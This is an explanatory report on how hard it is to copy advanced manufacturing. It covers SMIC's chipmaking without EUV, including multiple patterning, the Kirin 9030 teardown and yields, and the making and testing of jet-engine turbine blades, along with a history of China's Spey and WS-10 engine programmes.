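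The finest wires in SMIC's newest process have a pitch of 32.5 nm, so no DUV machine could print them directly. Multiple patterning gets round this by using the printed lines as scaffolding for finer ones:

1. The machine prints a row of temporary ridges, say 20 nm wide at a pitch of 80 nm. (A ridge can be much narrower than the pitch, because engineers can trim it after printing.)
2. A deposition tool coats everything with an even film 20 nm thick.
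3. An etching tool that cuts straight down clears the film from the tops of the ridges and from the floor between them. The film on the sides of the ridges remains, as thin walls.
4. A second etch dissolves the ridges. Each one leaves two walls behind, so the pitch is now 40 nm.
5. The walls protect the material underneath while another etch transfers the pattern into the layer itself.

This is double patterning. For quadruple patterning, the fab coats the walls with film in turn and halves the pitch again.

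The method makes only parallel lines, and each pair of walls joins in a loop around the end of its ridge. A circuit needs separate wires of different lengths, so the fab has to expose the layer again, sometimes several times, to cut the lines in the right places. When the wires are about 20 nm wide, a cut that lands a few nanometres off can damage the wire next to it. For many such layers, EUV can draw the whole pattern in one exposure, including the line ends.

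Small errors in the film's thickness also matter. In the example above, the gap that a ridge leaves behind is 20 nm wide, and so is the gap between neighbouring ridges' walls (80 − 20 − 2 × 20). If the film is 1 nm too thick, the second gap shrinks to 18 nm while the first stays at 20. Every second gap on the wafer is then wrong even if the lithography was perfect, and quadruple patterning repeats the film step, so the error can occur twice.

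The extra work needed to make up for the missing machine lowers yield and slows learning, because each wafer takes longer to finish. As an illustration, suppose quadruple patterning and its cuts add 20 steps on each of five layers. If each step succeeds 99.9% of the time, those 100 steps lose about a tenth of the output. If each layer also needs three more trips through lithography and etching, at a day per trip, the wafer spends 15 more days in the fab. Engineers who test one fix after another then get about three and a half attempts a year instead of four.

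None of this is secret or specific to China. TSMC made its first 7 nm chips without EUV, and Intel's 10 nm process, which used quadruple patterning, arrived years late even though Intel could buy any machine it wanted. Because an experienced team with full access to suppliers struggled with the same technique, SMIC's difficulties are weak evidence that it lacks tacit knowledge.

### Inside the Kirin 9030

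Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor, which went on sale in late 2025, is the first known product of SMIC's next process, N+3. Two firms have taken it apart. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) describes a teardown by the research company SemiAnalysis. The team cut very thin slices through the chip, photographed them with an electron microscope and measured the features in the images. They did the same to a cheap MediaTek phone chip made on TSMC's N6, a process that uses some EUV and entered volume production in 2020.

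| | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transistors per mm² | 113.4 million | 107.7 million |
| Gate pitch | 57 nm | 57 nm |
| Height of a standard cell | 228 nm | 240 nm |
| Pitch of the lowest wires | 32.5 nm | about 40 nm |
| Patterning of the lowest wires | quadruple | double |

The density figures are a standard weighted average of two common circuit blocks, each built from small circuits called "cells" that designers arrange in rows. The gate pitch, which sets how closely transistors sit along a row, is the same in both processes, so SMIC's density advantage of about 5% comes from its shorter cells. Shorter cells leave less room for wires, so SMIC had to pack the wires more tightly than TSMC did, which required quadruple patterning.

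SMIC's N+3 process is 38% less dense overall than the densest version of Intel's newest process, 18A. The lowest wires in N+3 are closer together than those in Intel's latest laptop chips, which have a pitch of 36 nm, but Ahmad and Wagner warn against reading much into that. 18A moves the power lines to the back of the wafer, which leaves more room for wires on the front.

Density is also a poor measure of how well the chip runs. The Kirin 9030 Pro performs like Android flagships from about three years earlier. On integer tests, a low-power Apple core does 20% more work with 1 watt than Huawei's fastest core does with 4.5 watts, making it more than five times as efficient. Apple's 2020 M1, built on TSMC's 5 nm process, was 57% faster than the Huawei core at similar power.

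These comparisons reflect both SMIC's manufacturing and Huawei's designs, and Ahmad and Wagner blame both. Nobody has made the same design on N+3 and N6, and the budget MediaTek chip is too different from the Kirin to substitute for that test. The teardown is firm evidence that SMIC has matched N6 in density, but there is much weaker evidence that it trails N6, and not just TSMC's later processes, in speed or efficiency.

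TSMC has meanwhile moved from 5 nm to 3 nm and then to 2 nm. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed*, based on a separate teardown, places N+3 well short of TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm processes. *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A* (Shilov, 2026) also finds that N+3 can't deliver the performance or efficiency of modern processes.

### What slices can and cannot show

Much like Polanyi's imagined map of the body in thin slices, a teardown gives the position, size and shape of nearly everything in the finished chip. Analysts can sometimes infer from this how the chip was made. For example, the fins in SMIC's chip, the thin ridges of silicon that form its transistors, were irregularly spaced in the processor cores, and two patterning schemes could have explained the spacing. When SemiAnalysis also measured the fins in a block of memory, a single scheme fitted both,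 in which one pattern is printed at a spacing of 128 nm that is then halved twice to 32 nm. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* reconstructs the complete set of lithography masks.

But the slices don't show the gases, temperatures and timings that produced those shapes, or the settings that engineers tried and abandoned. They also can't show the yield, because every chip on sale has already passed its tests.

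The same limits applied to SMIC when it was learning from TSMC. Its engineers could buy a phone and measure the N7 chip inside to learn what to aim for, but the recipe had to come from former TSMC employees, stolen documents or their own experiments. N+3 also has features that N6 lacks, such as electrical contacts directly on top of the active part of the transistor, and its fins are taller and narrower. Some of these ideas had already appeared at Intel, but SMIC could not have got N+3 just by copying N6, so it can evidently now develop a process as well as reproduce one.

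### How many of the chips work?

Neither SMIC nor Huawei publishes a yield for N+3. Rajesh Krishnamurthy, an analyst at TechInsights, expects "significant yield challenges", mainly because of the tightly packed wires, but gives no number. The best-known figures are for N+2. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that close to 40% of Huawei's Ascend AI processors worked, up from about 20% a year earlier.

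Ascend chips are large, so even a fairly low defect density can reduce their yield to 40%. For a chip of 6 cm², the simple yield formula gives about 0.15 defects per square centimetre at a 40% yield, which is not far from what a healthy process achieves, and about 0.27 at a 20% yield. The chip's size is an assumption, and the calculation would understate SMIC's defect density if Huawei counts partly broken chips as good ones. Still, if the reported figures are roughly right, SMIC nearly halved its defect density in a year without an EUV machine.

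SMIC's accounts give more exact figures, but they are less relevant. In the third quarter of 2026 it had record revenue of $3.19 billion, a third more than a year before, according to *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Its plants ran at 97.3% of capacity, and its gross margin rose from 22% to 29.9% over the year, although SMIC expected 26–28% in the next quarter. Customers in China provided 90.8% of sales, according to *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026). SMIC clearly has orders to learn from, which new foundries usually struggle to find.

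Those orders are mostly for older kinds of chip. By the same site's calculation, SMIC earned about $1,008 per 8-inch-equivalent wafer, which is roughly $2,300 for the 12-inch wafers that modern plants use. A wafer of 7 nm-class chips normally sells for several times as much. Phones accounted for 14.3% of SMIC's wafer revenue, down from 21.5% a year earlier. Its co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, attributed the strong quarter to AI-related demand, but the products he named were power chips, specialty memory and controllers. The results combine all of SMIC's chips, so they can't show whether N+3 makes or loses money.

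### China's attempt to build its own machines

Reuters reported in December 2025 that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV machine early that year. The machine could produce EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

The project repeats SMIC's early history, but with chipmaking machines rather than chips. Its core is a group of former ASML engineers, many of them recently retired, who work under false names. Reuters' sources said that copying the machine without them would have been nearly impossible. One recruit, Lin Nan, used to head ASML's work on light sources. Around 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble components from EUV and DUV machines while a camera films each desk. Workers who reassemble a part successfully receive a bonus.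 The filming looks like an attempt to record a manual skill so that other people can follow it.

The prototype's biggest weakness is its optics. ASML's mirrors take months to make, and ASML buys them from the German company Zeiss, so an engineer could spend a career at ASML without learning how to make them. The Shenzhen team has also relied on parts from old ASML machines and on restricted components from Nikon and Canon. A machine built from salvaged parts can show that the team understands the design, but China can't produce many machines that way.

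ASML took about 18 years to get from its first prototype, in 2001, to commercial chips. Jeff Koch, a SemiAnalysis analyst who used to work at ASML, points out that China starts with the knowledge that the approach works. Even so, the 2028 target allows only three years.

In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed a 15-watt EUV light source that it said was 90% Chinese-made. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, estimates that it is three to five years from mass production. ASML needed about 250 watts to expose 125 wafers an hour, so 15 watts would expose seven or eight if output rises in proportion to power. Experts cited in Jo (2026), *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, doubt that China can build a viable machine within a decade. One of them, Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University, notes that state-backed projects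 have to show results and that publicity about a prototype can attract funds.

China has made more progress with DUV. In 2026 it began producing its own immersion machines for limited commercial deployment, according to *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026). Financial News (2026) reports that they remain well behind ASML's in performance, productivity and yield. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, the country's main lithography company, says its simpler "dry" machines have processed more than 10 million wafers at Chinese chipmakers. If that is true, its engineers now have plenty of production experience, although on much coarser patterns. Domestic immersion machines would give SMIC a fallback if it lost spare parts and service for its ASML machines, but it would still need multiple patterning.

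### Catching up, or paying more for each step

Optimists can point to SMIC's steady progress from 28 nm to N+3 in about eight years, despite controls that many people expected to stop it at 14 nm. Xiang Ligang, who heads a Beijing technology institute, told Ma, a reporter for the state-run Global Times, that the gap with the international frontier "is no longer wide". *China's advanced-chip gap could close well before its lithography gap does* (Yu, 2026) describes a near-frenzied expansion of Chinese capacity, driven by the wish for national control over critical processes. According to Ahmad and Wagner, SMIC is also licensing N+2 and N+3 to another Chinese foundry group, Hua Hong, because the government told it to. This resembles TSMC's situation in Arizona more than SMIC's in 2000, since those who know the process are supposed to help those learning it.

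The other reading is that SMIC can keep advancing, but that each step costs more than the last. *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) lists bigger chips, lower yields and longer manufacturing times among the drawbacks of doing without EUV, and cites experts who think further advances are unlikely to pay. According to Ahmad and Wagner, a successor to N+3 that reached the density of TSMC's 5 nm process would require SMIC to shorten its cells again and probably use quadruple patterning on one or two more layers of wiring. They consider each change plausible alone, but think that making them together would be harder than the move from N+2 to N+3. A further process might approach the density of 18A's faster, less dense cells if SMIC also moved power lines to the back of the wafer, but at a much higher cost than its competitors pay.

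Huawei's answer is to stack layers of circuitry, which shortens the wires between them. It aims for 295 million transistors per square millimetre by 2031, counting all the layers in a stack. Counted the same way, an AMD chip that TSMC makes reaches 460 million in 2026.

The dates slightly favour the second reading. SMIC's N+2 reached phones about five years after TSMC's N7, and N+3 followed N6 by about the same interval, so SMIC was keeping pace but not catching up. TSMC began making 5 nm chips in volume in 2020. When Ahmad and Wagner published their teardown in June 2026, a Chinese process of that density was still hypothetical, so the lag at that level had already reached six years. But a government that wants secure supplies may accept a long lag and a high price. Huawei can't buy from TSMC at all, so its alternative to an expensive SMIC chip is having no advanced chip.

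## How a turbofan's hot section is made and proved

A chipmaker learns within about three months whether a wafer worked, and most bad chips fail their tests before anyone buys them. An engine maker may wait years to learn whether a turbine blade lasts, because a blade can pass every inspection at the foundry and still wear out thousands of hours too early. By then, hundreds of aircraft may be flying with blades like it. That delay is probably as big an obstacle to copying an engine as making the blade is.

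### Metal in gas hot enough to melt it

The hot section consists of the combustor, where the fuel burns, and the turbine behind it. Engineers want the gas entering the turbine to be as hot as possible because the compressor uses so much of the turbine's power. It takes roughly half of the energy the turbine extracts, according to Brian Potter's essay on jet engines, excerpted in Isegoria's *Why it’s so hard to build a jet engine* (2025). Compressing a kilogram of air takes the same work however hot the fuel later makes it. Suppose hotter gas raises the turbine's output from 100 units to 110, and the compressor still needs 50. The power left over rises from 50 to 60, a gain of a fifth. The engine burns more fuel, but its losses in the compressor are now smaller relative to its output, so it also becomes more efficient.

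In modern high-performance engines, this gas can be hotter than 1,650°C. According to Langston's *A Singular Sensation*, conventionally cast blade alloys melt at about 1,200 to 1,370°C, and blades have to stay at 80–90% of their melting temperature to remain sound. Engine makers use three methods to keep blades within that range.

Turbine blades consist of nickel superalloys, which stay strong unusually close to their melting point. The main ingredients are public. Machine Design's *Single-Crystal Turbine Blades Earn ASME Milestone Status* (2018) lists those of PWA 1484, an alloy that Pratt & Whitney developed in the early 1980s: 59% nickel, 10% cobalt, 9% tantalum, 6% each of aluminium and tungsten, and 10% other elements, including 3% rhenium. Rhenium raises the temperature the alloy can stand, but it is a scarce by-product of copper and molybdenum mining, so a rival who knew the formula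 would still have needed a supply of it. Pratt signed a long-term supply contract with a Chilean mining company before committing to the alloy.

The second defence is cooling. Air from the compressor flows through passages inside the blade, leaves through small holes and spreads over the surface as a protective film. Rolls-Royce's foundry in Derby aims for blades that stay below 1,050°C in gas at around 1,600°C, according to Foundry Trade Journal's *Flying High*. Compressing the cooling air takes energy, so a design that needs less of this air saves fuel.

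The third is a thin ceramic coating that insulates the metal. According to Machine Design, it lets the gas run roughly 55 to 165°C hotter.

The metal also grows an oxide layer that protects it from further attack, but traces of sulphur make the layer flake off. PCC Airfoils' *Turbine Airfoil Manufacturing Technology*, a report on a US government programme that ended in 1999, describes tests of an alloy with 2.1 parts per million of sulphur and of versions with less than one. At 1,038°C, the benefit of lower sulphur took more than twelve weeks to become clear. There was little difference after 2,000 hours, but after 4,000 hours the attack on the cleaner metal was only about half as deep.

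Aakash says newcomers lack this kind of trace-element knowledge. It took a long time to acquire, but it has been in a public report for more than 25 years.

### What 25 degrees cost

Hot metal under load slowly stretches, which engineers call creep, and eventually breaks. Machine Design mentions turbine blades undergoing accelerations of 20,000 times gravity. At that acceleration, a blade weighing a third of a kilogram pulls outwards with a force equal to the weight of more than six tonnes.

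Engineers often estimate how long a metal will last with the Larson-Miller relation. It holds that, at a fixed stress,

T × (20 + log t) = constant

where T is the temperature in kelvins, t is the time to failure in hours, and the logarithm is to base 10. Take a blade that lasts 30,000 hours at 1,300 K, which is 1,027°C. The constant is 1,300 × (20 + 4.477), or about 31,820. At 1,325 K, 20 + log t must equal 31,820 / 1,325, or 24.015. Log t is then 4.015, and the blade lasts about 10,400 hours.

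| Metal temperature | Life at the same stress |
| --- | --- |
| 1,275 K | 91,000 hours |
| 1,300 K | 30,000 hours |
| 1,325 K | 10,400 hours |
| 1,350 K | 3,700 hours |
| 1,400 K | 540 hours |

A blade that runs 2% hotter loses about two-thirds of its life, and slightly worse cooling is enough to cause this. Suppose the gas is at 1,873 K (1,600°C) and the cooling air is at 900 K. To hold the metal at 1,300 K, the cooling has to bring it 59% of the way from the gas temperature down to the air temperature. At 56%, the metal is at 1,325 K. A slightly blocked passage or a slightly misplaced row of holes could cause that difference.

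A manufacturer whose alloy or cooling is a little worse than its competitors' can run its engine as hot as theirs and replace blades far more often, or run it cooler and burn more fuel. The engine works either way, but airlines have a reason to buy a competitor's.

The relation also lets engineers substitute a test of about three weeks at 1,400 K for one of more than three years at 1,300 K. This is reliable only if the metal fails in the same way at both temperatures, and it covers only creep. Dust, corrosion and vibration need other tests.

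### Why makers cast blades as single crystals

An ordinary metal casting is made of many small crystals, called grains. Creep, cracks and corrosion tend to start at the boundaries between grains. In the early 1960s Pratt & Whitney set out to make turbine blades with no grain boundaries.

Frank VerSnyder had part of the idea while working at General Electric. He saw that if the metal froze from one end of the blade to the other, the grains would form long columns and no boundary would run across the blade. General Electric neither patented nor used the idea. VerSnyder later developed it at Pratt, which put such blades into production engines in 1969. Researchers there then noticed that a bend in the mould reduced the number of crystals that could grow past it. A spiral channel, known as a pigtail, let only one through.

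Pratt took about ten years to go from the concept of a single-crystal blade to manufacturing one, using a laboratory that had more than 200 staff at its peak. The blades last up to nine times as long as ordinary castings under creep and thermal fatigue. The principle has long been public, and several other manufacturers have adopted it.

### From wax to finished blade

Casting starts with a ceramic core shaped like the blade's cooling passages. Workers clamp the core inside a metal die and inject wax around it to form a wax blade with the core inside. They then attach a wax spiral to the bottom.

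The core must stay exactly in place. *Modern single-crystal turbine blade casting (core shift defect)*, a transcribed lecture from 2011, gives a wall thickness of as little as 0.38 mm, so a core that shifts by 0.25 mm thins the wall on one side by two-thirds. At Derby, platinum wires hold the core in place and later dissolve into the alloy. Cores can also break, and PCC Airfoils found that breakage depended less on the ceramic than on the die used to shape it. Its report lists the cores' ingredients, such as silica and zircon, but not the proportions.

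Robots at Derby then dip the wax into a ceramic slurry to build the shell, starting with one thin coat and adding four to seven more. Steam melts out the wax quickly, before it can expand much, and a kiln burns off the rest. This leaves a hollow mould with the core still inside. Liquid metal can seep into fine cracks in the mould and form thin fins, on which unwanted crystals start to grow. PCC Airfoils reduced the problem with a better shell material and carefully controlled drying, but published neither the recipe nor the drying conditions.

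Foundries cast several blades in a cluster. *Single-crystal turbine blade growth in gradient furnaces*, from the same lecture course, gives cluster sizes of four at Rolls-Royce and 16 to 24 at General Electric and Pratt. Blades in a cluster partly shade one another from the furnace's heat, so settings that suit one arrangement may not suit another. Successful firms have evidently solved the same problem in different ways, and someone who stole part of one firm's process could not simply combine it with part of another's.

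The mould then goes into a vacuum furnace, where it stands on a cooled copper plate. The furnace pours in molten alloy at about 1,500°C, then slowly lowers the mould through an opening into a cold chamber. The usual speed is a few millimetres a minute, according to Ma (2018), *Novel casting processes for single-crystal turbine blades of superalloys*. At 3 mm a minute, a mould 30 cm tall takes 100 minutes. The metal freezes from the bottom up. Many crystals start to grow on the copper plate, but only one gets through the spiral, and it becomes the blade.

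Stray crystals often form at the blade's platform, a ledge that sticks out near its root. The thin corners of the ledge lose heat faster than the thick junction where it meets the blade. The main crystal has to grow out through that hot junction to reach the corners, and while it does, the liquid there cools below its freezing point. If the liquid gets cold enough before the crystal arrives, new crystals form. Ma shows that an alloy that tolerates only about 10 degrees of such cooling grew three stray crystals on its platform, while one that tolerates more than 50 degrees grew none under similar conditions. Changing the alloy can therefore spoil a casting process that used to work.

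Stray crystals are a serious fault in a single-crystal blade because its alloy lacks the elements that strengthen grain boundaries. Ordinary blade alloys contain carbon, boron and zirconium for this purpose. Developers removed them from single-crystal alloys because a single crystal has no boundaries and the three elements shortened its fatigue life. Ma writes that a single-crystal casting with a boundary is worse than an ordinary casting. In PCC Airfoils' tests, a mismatch in orientation of more than 8 degrees between two crystals cut the time to rupture by 90%.

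The most important furnace settings are mould temperature, metal temperature and withdrawal speed. PCC Airfoils found acceptable values for one blade through five casting trials, guided by computer simulations and the results of earlier trials. The report does not give those values. It also says that the exact places to attach extra channels, which feed the main crystal into the corners, still had to be worked out.

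After casting, workers break off the shell, cut the blades free and dissolve the cores in a caustic solution. A heat treatment then evens out the alloy's composition. The treatment can ruin a blade that had no defects until then, because new crystals can grow wherever strain built up in the metal as it cooled and shrank against the stiff mould. In *Advanced Solidification Processing of an Industrial Gas Turbine Engine Component*, Clemens, Price and Bellows compared a standard furnace with one that produced a sharper change in temperature between its hot and cold parts. The new furnace reduced freckles, chains of small grains that had accounted for half of all defects, but misaligned crystals and crystals that formed in the heat treatment became more common.

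Inspectors etch the surface with acid to reveal the grains, X-ray the blade and apply a penetrating dye that shows cracks. Inspectors at Derby check every metal part, and the 2011 lecture describes scanning every blade in three dimensions to measure its walls. None of these methods measures how many hours the blade will last.

### How many castings pass

Experienced foundries clearly get good blades from most of their castings. PCC Airfoils put the yield of aircraft blades at "approaching 90%" in 1999. Clemens and colleagues, two of whom worked for the casting company Howmet, wrote in 2003 that foundries commonly achieved more than 95%. A 2020 review, *On the Fabrication of Metallic Single Crystal Turbine Blades*, assumes that about 10% of single-crystal blades are scrapped before use, while the 2011 lecturer hoped to keep scrap below 30%. Some of these figures may count only faults in the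 crystal, while others may count every reason for rejection, including thin walls.

Yields were lower when PCC Airfoils tried to apply its aircraft methods to larger blades for power stations, about 25 and 36 cm long. It made 24 castings of the smaller design. Metal leaked from a cracked mould in four of them, and five met the standard for aircraft blades. The company reported a yield of 25%, which evidently leaves out the four leaks. The larger design reached 23% after three trials. For a third part, a nozzle, handling damage made three of the first four moulds unusable.

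These were early trials, meant to show that the method could work. But even a foundry with all the tacit knowledge of an established maker saw its yield fall from about 90% to 25% when the shape changed. Much of its knowledge must have been specific to particular parts, and it had to learn what the new shape required by making castings.

A state that wanted its own engines could afford low blade yields. The 2020 review describes an engine with 124 single-crystal blades in its high-pressure turbine, and the lecture puts the cost of a blade at about $6,000. If that price assumes a 90% yield, the set costs roughly $740,000. At 25% it would cost about $2.7 million, and the extra $2 million per engine would hurt a commercial manufacturer. Blades that pass inspection and then wear out early are harder to deal with, because spending more at the foundry would not separate them from the good ones.

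The equipment is also harder to buy than chipmaking equipment. Chip factories get most of their machines from suppliers that serve the whole industry. Howmet builds many of its own, including core-making equipment, shell lines and coating furnaces, and keeps its own databases for simulating castings, according to ASM International (2025). No single supplier is as central as ASML is in chipmaking, so governments have less to ban, but a newcomer also can't order a complete working line.

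### Proving an engine

Engine makers usually test from the bottom up. The physicist Richard Feynman described the method in his appendix to the report on the Challenger disaster, which akkartik (2008) quotes. Engineers first use test rigs to learn the limits of the materials. They then design and test larger parts, such as bearings, one at a time, and correct the faults they find while changes are still fairly cheap. By the time they assemble the whole engine, they understand its parts well enough to isolate most failures.

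The complete engine must then satisfy an aviation regulator. American rules require an endurance test of at least 150 hours, much of it at or near full power. Test crews also fire dead birds into a running engine and feed it water, ice and hail. In the blade-off test, they release a fan blade at full speed, usually with a small explosive charge. The casing must contain the pieces, and the engine must not catch fire or break away from its mountings.

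The regulator's tests mostly cover events that happen quickly. The minimum endurance run is less than 1% of the 25,000 hours that Machine Design gives as a typical interval between overhauls. Manufacturers run their engines much longer than the minimum and use harsh conditions to speed up wear, but they can't reproduce every combination of heat, dust, salt and flying habits that the engines will encounter in airline service.

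Testing therefore continues in service. IATA's *Single aisle aircraft engines MRO* (2026), a study for the airlines' trade association, describes early problems as typical of any new engine. The turbine blades in CFM's Leap wore out quickly in hot and dusty places. A new blade for one version was certified in December 2024, more than eight years after that version entered service. The study projects that fitting many of the fixes across the fleet will take another three to five years. When an engine comes back to the workshop early, its maker learns something that a firm without engines in service has no way to learn.

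### The geared turbofan's contaminated discs

Pratt & Whitney's geared turbofan has a gearbox between the fan and the turbine that drives it, so that each can turn at a suitable speed. The engine powers many of Airbus's A320neo airliners. Its most expensive fault was in the discs that carry the blades of the high-pressure turbine and compressor.

Pratt makes these discs from a very fine metal powder. AirInsight reports that some of the powder from one of Pratt's own plants contained microscopic particles of iron. Such contamination can start a crack, which grows with repeated flights. If a disc bursts, the engine's casing can't be relied on to stop the fragments, so the manufacturer has to make sure discs never burst in service.

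The affected discs date from the last quarter of 2015 to the third quarter of 2021. Pratt found the problem after a disc failed in March 2020 in a V2500, an older type of engine. Further investigation showed that the geared turbofan had the same problem, which Pratt's parent company, RTX, announced in July 2023. By September RTX expected 600 to 700 extra workshop visits and a gross cost of $6 billion to $7 billion.

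RTX later forecast that the number of grounded aircraft would peak at 350 in early 2024. According to IATA, 648 aircraft with geared turbofans, 28% of the fleet, were in storage in March 2025. That count includes aircraft grounded by other technical problems and by shortages of parts and workshop space. Inspecting an engine, including disassembly and reassembly, should take 120 days, but some airlines waited up to 300. The Air Current (2026) reported that hundreds of aircraft were still grounded in spring 2026.

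The engine also had cracked compressor parts, oil leaks, vibration and turbine blades that wore too fast. Even without the disc inspections, it lasted only 5,000 to 6,000 flights between workshop visits, while mature engines of this class typically last 15,000 to 20,000.

Pratt had these troubles even though it had been making jet engines for more than half a century and had pioneered the single-crystal blade, so a failure in a newcomer's engine doesn't necessarily show that the newcomer lacks tacit knowledge. The established makers' advantage may be partly that they can survive such failures. Pratt could afford the repairs, and in 2026 Airbus still wanted more engines than Pratt had agreed to supply. A new manufacturer with more than a quarter of its fleet in storage would probably have lost its customers.

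### What a new engine costs

Pratt first flew the geared turbofan in 2008 and delivered the first production engine in 2016, according to Wolf Street's *The Engines of Large Airliners and the Costly Challenges Manufacturers Face* (2019), which puts the programme's cost at $10 billion. Potter gives the same figure as an estimate. It is about twice AlixPartners' minimum for the Leap, although the two totals may not cover the same work.

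Engines were already very expensive fifty years ago. Rolls-Royce spent $874 million on its RB211, close to $7 billion in 2025 money, and the delays and overruns bankrupted the company. The British government had to nationalise it.

The spending also continues after delivery. In 2018 Pratt paid $50 million to correct a seal on 98 geared turbofans, about half a million dollars each. According to Aviation Week's *Pratt Says GTF Upgrade Kit On Track For 2027 Rollout*, an upgrade kit for the hot section is due in 2027. That is 19 years after the engine's first flight. Some of the groundwork takes as long as developing the engine. The widely used blade alloy CMSX-4 took more than a decade to develop, according to the 2020 review.

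Potter argues that building a jet engine that works is easier than building one airlines will buy. Airlines will only buy a new engine if it improves on those already for sale, so each project involves temperatures, pressures and materials that engineers understand less well. A newcomer could avoid some of that risk by aiming for the performance of an engine from ten or twenty years ago, but it would then need customers who were willing or required to burn more fuel.

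## China's engine programmes: licences, copying and espionage

China's air force has often had to accept engines that burned too much fuel or wore out early, because the Soviet Union withdrew its help in 1960 and Western countries embargoed arms sales after the Tiananmen Square massacre in 1989. Chinese engine makers therefore had a buyer while they learned. They also had licences, imported engines to take apart and, at times, stolen files. Even so, they did not replace Russian engines in most new fighters until about 2020, and China's jet airliners still use Western turbofans.

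### The Spey licence

The Chinese aircraft industry began with Soviet blueprints, tools and advisers. *Buy, Build, or Steal* (Saunders and Wiseman, 2011) describes how the Shenyang Aircraft Factory set out in 1958 to build its version of the MiG-19 fighter with its own tooling and without Soviet advisers, although Soviet help was still on offer. By 1961 it had made a large number of fighters, all too poor to deliver to the air force. The lack of advisers was probably only part of the problem, because Chinese factories were putting quantity ahead of quality during the Great Leap Forward.

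The Spey, a Rolls-Royce turbofan that powered Britain's Phantom fighters, is a better test of what a licence can do because the seller offered so much. Talks began in 1972 and led to a 1975 agreement under which Britain supplied 50 engines and full production rights. Rolls-Royce also provided manufacturing facilities and help with testing. Cheung, Lucyshyn and Rigilano (2019), in *The Role of Technology Transfers in China’s Defense Technological and Industrial Development*, add that the Xi'an Aero-Engine Company acquired sophisticated lathes, milling machines and test equipment, and sent 400 engineers and workers to Britain for short courses.

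Xi'an lacked practice. It agreed to assemble only ten engines, six from Rolls-Royce kits and four from parts it had made itself. A fault that affects one engine in twenty has less than a one-in-five chance of appearing in any of those four.

Rolls-Royce sent experts to Xi'an, but their hosts kept them out of the factory. Chinese engineers visited them at their hotels to ask questions. The engineers could ask only about problems they already knew they had, and the laser builders Collins studied often did not know which details mattered. TSMC's experts in Arizona, by contrast, worked inside the plant. The Rolls-Royce advisers were baffled and pointed out that a company masters an engine by producing it in series, whereas the Chinese side believed it could take a few samples apart and copy them.

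In 1980 China proposed developing a new version of the Spey with Rolls-Royce, which declined because it saw no market for an update of an obsolete design. Closer cooperation began only in the second half of the 1990s. It included a joint factory, founded in 1996, that made turbine blades and guide vanes for civil engines. In 2001 Rolls-Royce sold China another 90 reconditioned Speys. China certified its own version, the WS-9, in 2003 and began series production in the late 2000s.

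Sources disagree about how long this took. *Powering Proliferation*, a Center for Strategic and International Studies brief by Holderness, Velazquez and colleagues, dates the sale to 1976. It says production took 30 years instead of the expected ten or so, but it also dates the first home-built engines to 2013, 37 years after the sale. Certification came 28 years after the 1975 agreement, and series production more than 30 years after it. The 2013 date may refer to a later stage, such as engines with no imported parts, but the brief doesn't explain it.

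A lack of tacit knowledge may explain some of those three decades, since Xi'an had the drawings, the machines and the legal right to use them, but the programme also suffered from neglect. Cheung and colleagues think the engine industry failed to catch up perhaps mainly because it lacked support from China's leaders, who gave priority to nuclear weapons and missiles and later cut military budgets. Over 20 years, China invested 150 million yuan in the WP-6, the turbojet that powered its main fighter, or about 5% of what a comparable Western programme cost. There was also little demand for the Spey, since the JH-7 fighter-bomber was the only air force plane that used it.

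The Soviet split had also left the industry short of people who could absorb what Rolls-Royce was offering. As late as 2010, the Chinese Academy of Engineering had only five aero-engine experts, most of them retired.

### Copying and the WS-10

The WS-10 had much stronger backing. Deng Xiaoping reportedly started the project in 1986 to match the Soviet AL-31, the engine of the Su-27 fighter.

Accounts of the WS-10's origins differ. Holderness and colleagues trace it to the Su-27 technology that Russia transferred in the 1990s, but that can't fully explain its origins if the project began in 1986. Other accounts describe it as a copy of the CFM56, an airliner engine whose core General Electric had first developed for a bomber, combined with lessons from an earlier Chinese turbofan that the government had abandoned. Both could be partly right if the project started from a Western engine and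 later took parts and ideas from a Russian one.

The first production engines used the AL-31's control system, which caused quality problems. A control system adjusts the fuel flow and other settings as the pilot moves the throttle, and its software has to suit the engine. The Russian manufacturer Salyut reportedly refused to sell the source code, and Chinese engineers may have spent almost 20 years writing their own. This knowledge was codified, and the engineers lacked it because the Russians kept it secret.

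Other problems had more to do with manufacturing. Russian sources reported in 2004 that the WS-10A fell short of its target thrust, and in 2005 that its compressors were too heavy. By 2009 it came close to the AL-31's performance but took much longer to build up thrust. That April the head of China's state aircraft company, Lin Zuoming, said the engine's quality was unsatisfactory. In December 2010 the Washington Post reported that the WS-10A ran for only 30 hours before it needed refurbishing, compared with 400 for the AL-31.

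Production went ahead anyway, and Chinese media reported that the factory built 266 engines for one type of fighter between 2010 and 2012, compared with ten Speys in the first Xi'an batch. In 2011 the state aircraft company began a campaign to improve quality control throughout its production chain. In 2018 state media said that new single-crystal turbine blades had raised the engine's life from 800 hours to 1,500.

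The Chinese government's choices of which aircraft to fit with the WS-10 are more convincing than these claims. The engine first went into twin-engined fighters, which can usually get home on one engine. By March 2020 it was also flying in the single-engined J-10C, which is usually lost if its engine fails. By late 2022 it had reached newly built J-15s, which fly from aircraft carriers and were the last Chinese-made fighters to switch from the AL-31. China would hardly have made these choices if it still expected the engine to need a major repair every 30 hours.

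Meanwhile, China kept buying Russian engines. Its purchases of the AL-31F rose from four in 2001 to 45 a year by 2011, according to Holderness and colleagues, and Russia agreed to build a plant in China to repair them. Staff who repair used engines learn which parts wear out and how, which they can't learn from a new engine on a test stand. In 2019 an official at Rostec, the state company that owns Russia's engine makers, publicly complained that China was copying Russian engines and aircraft.

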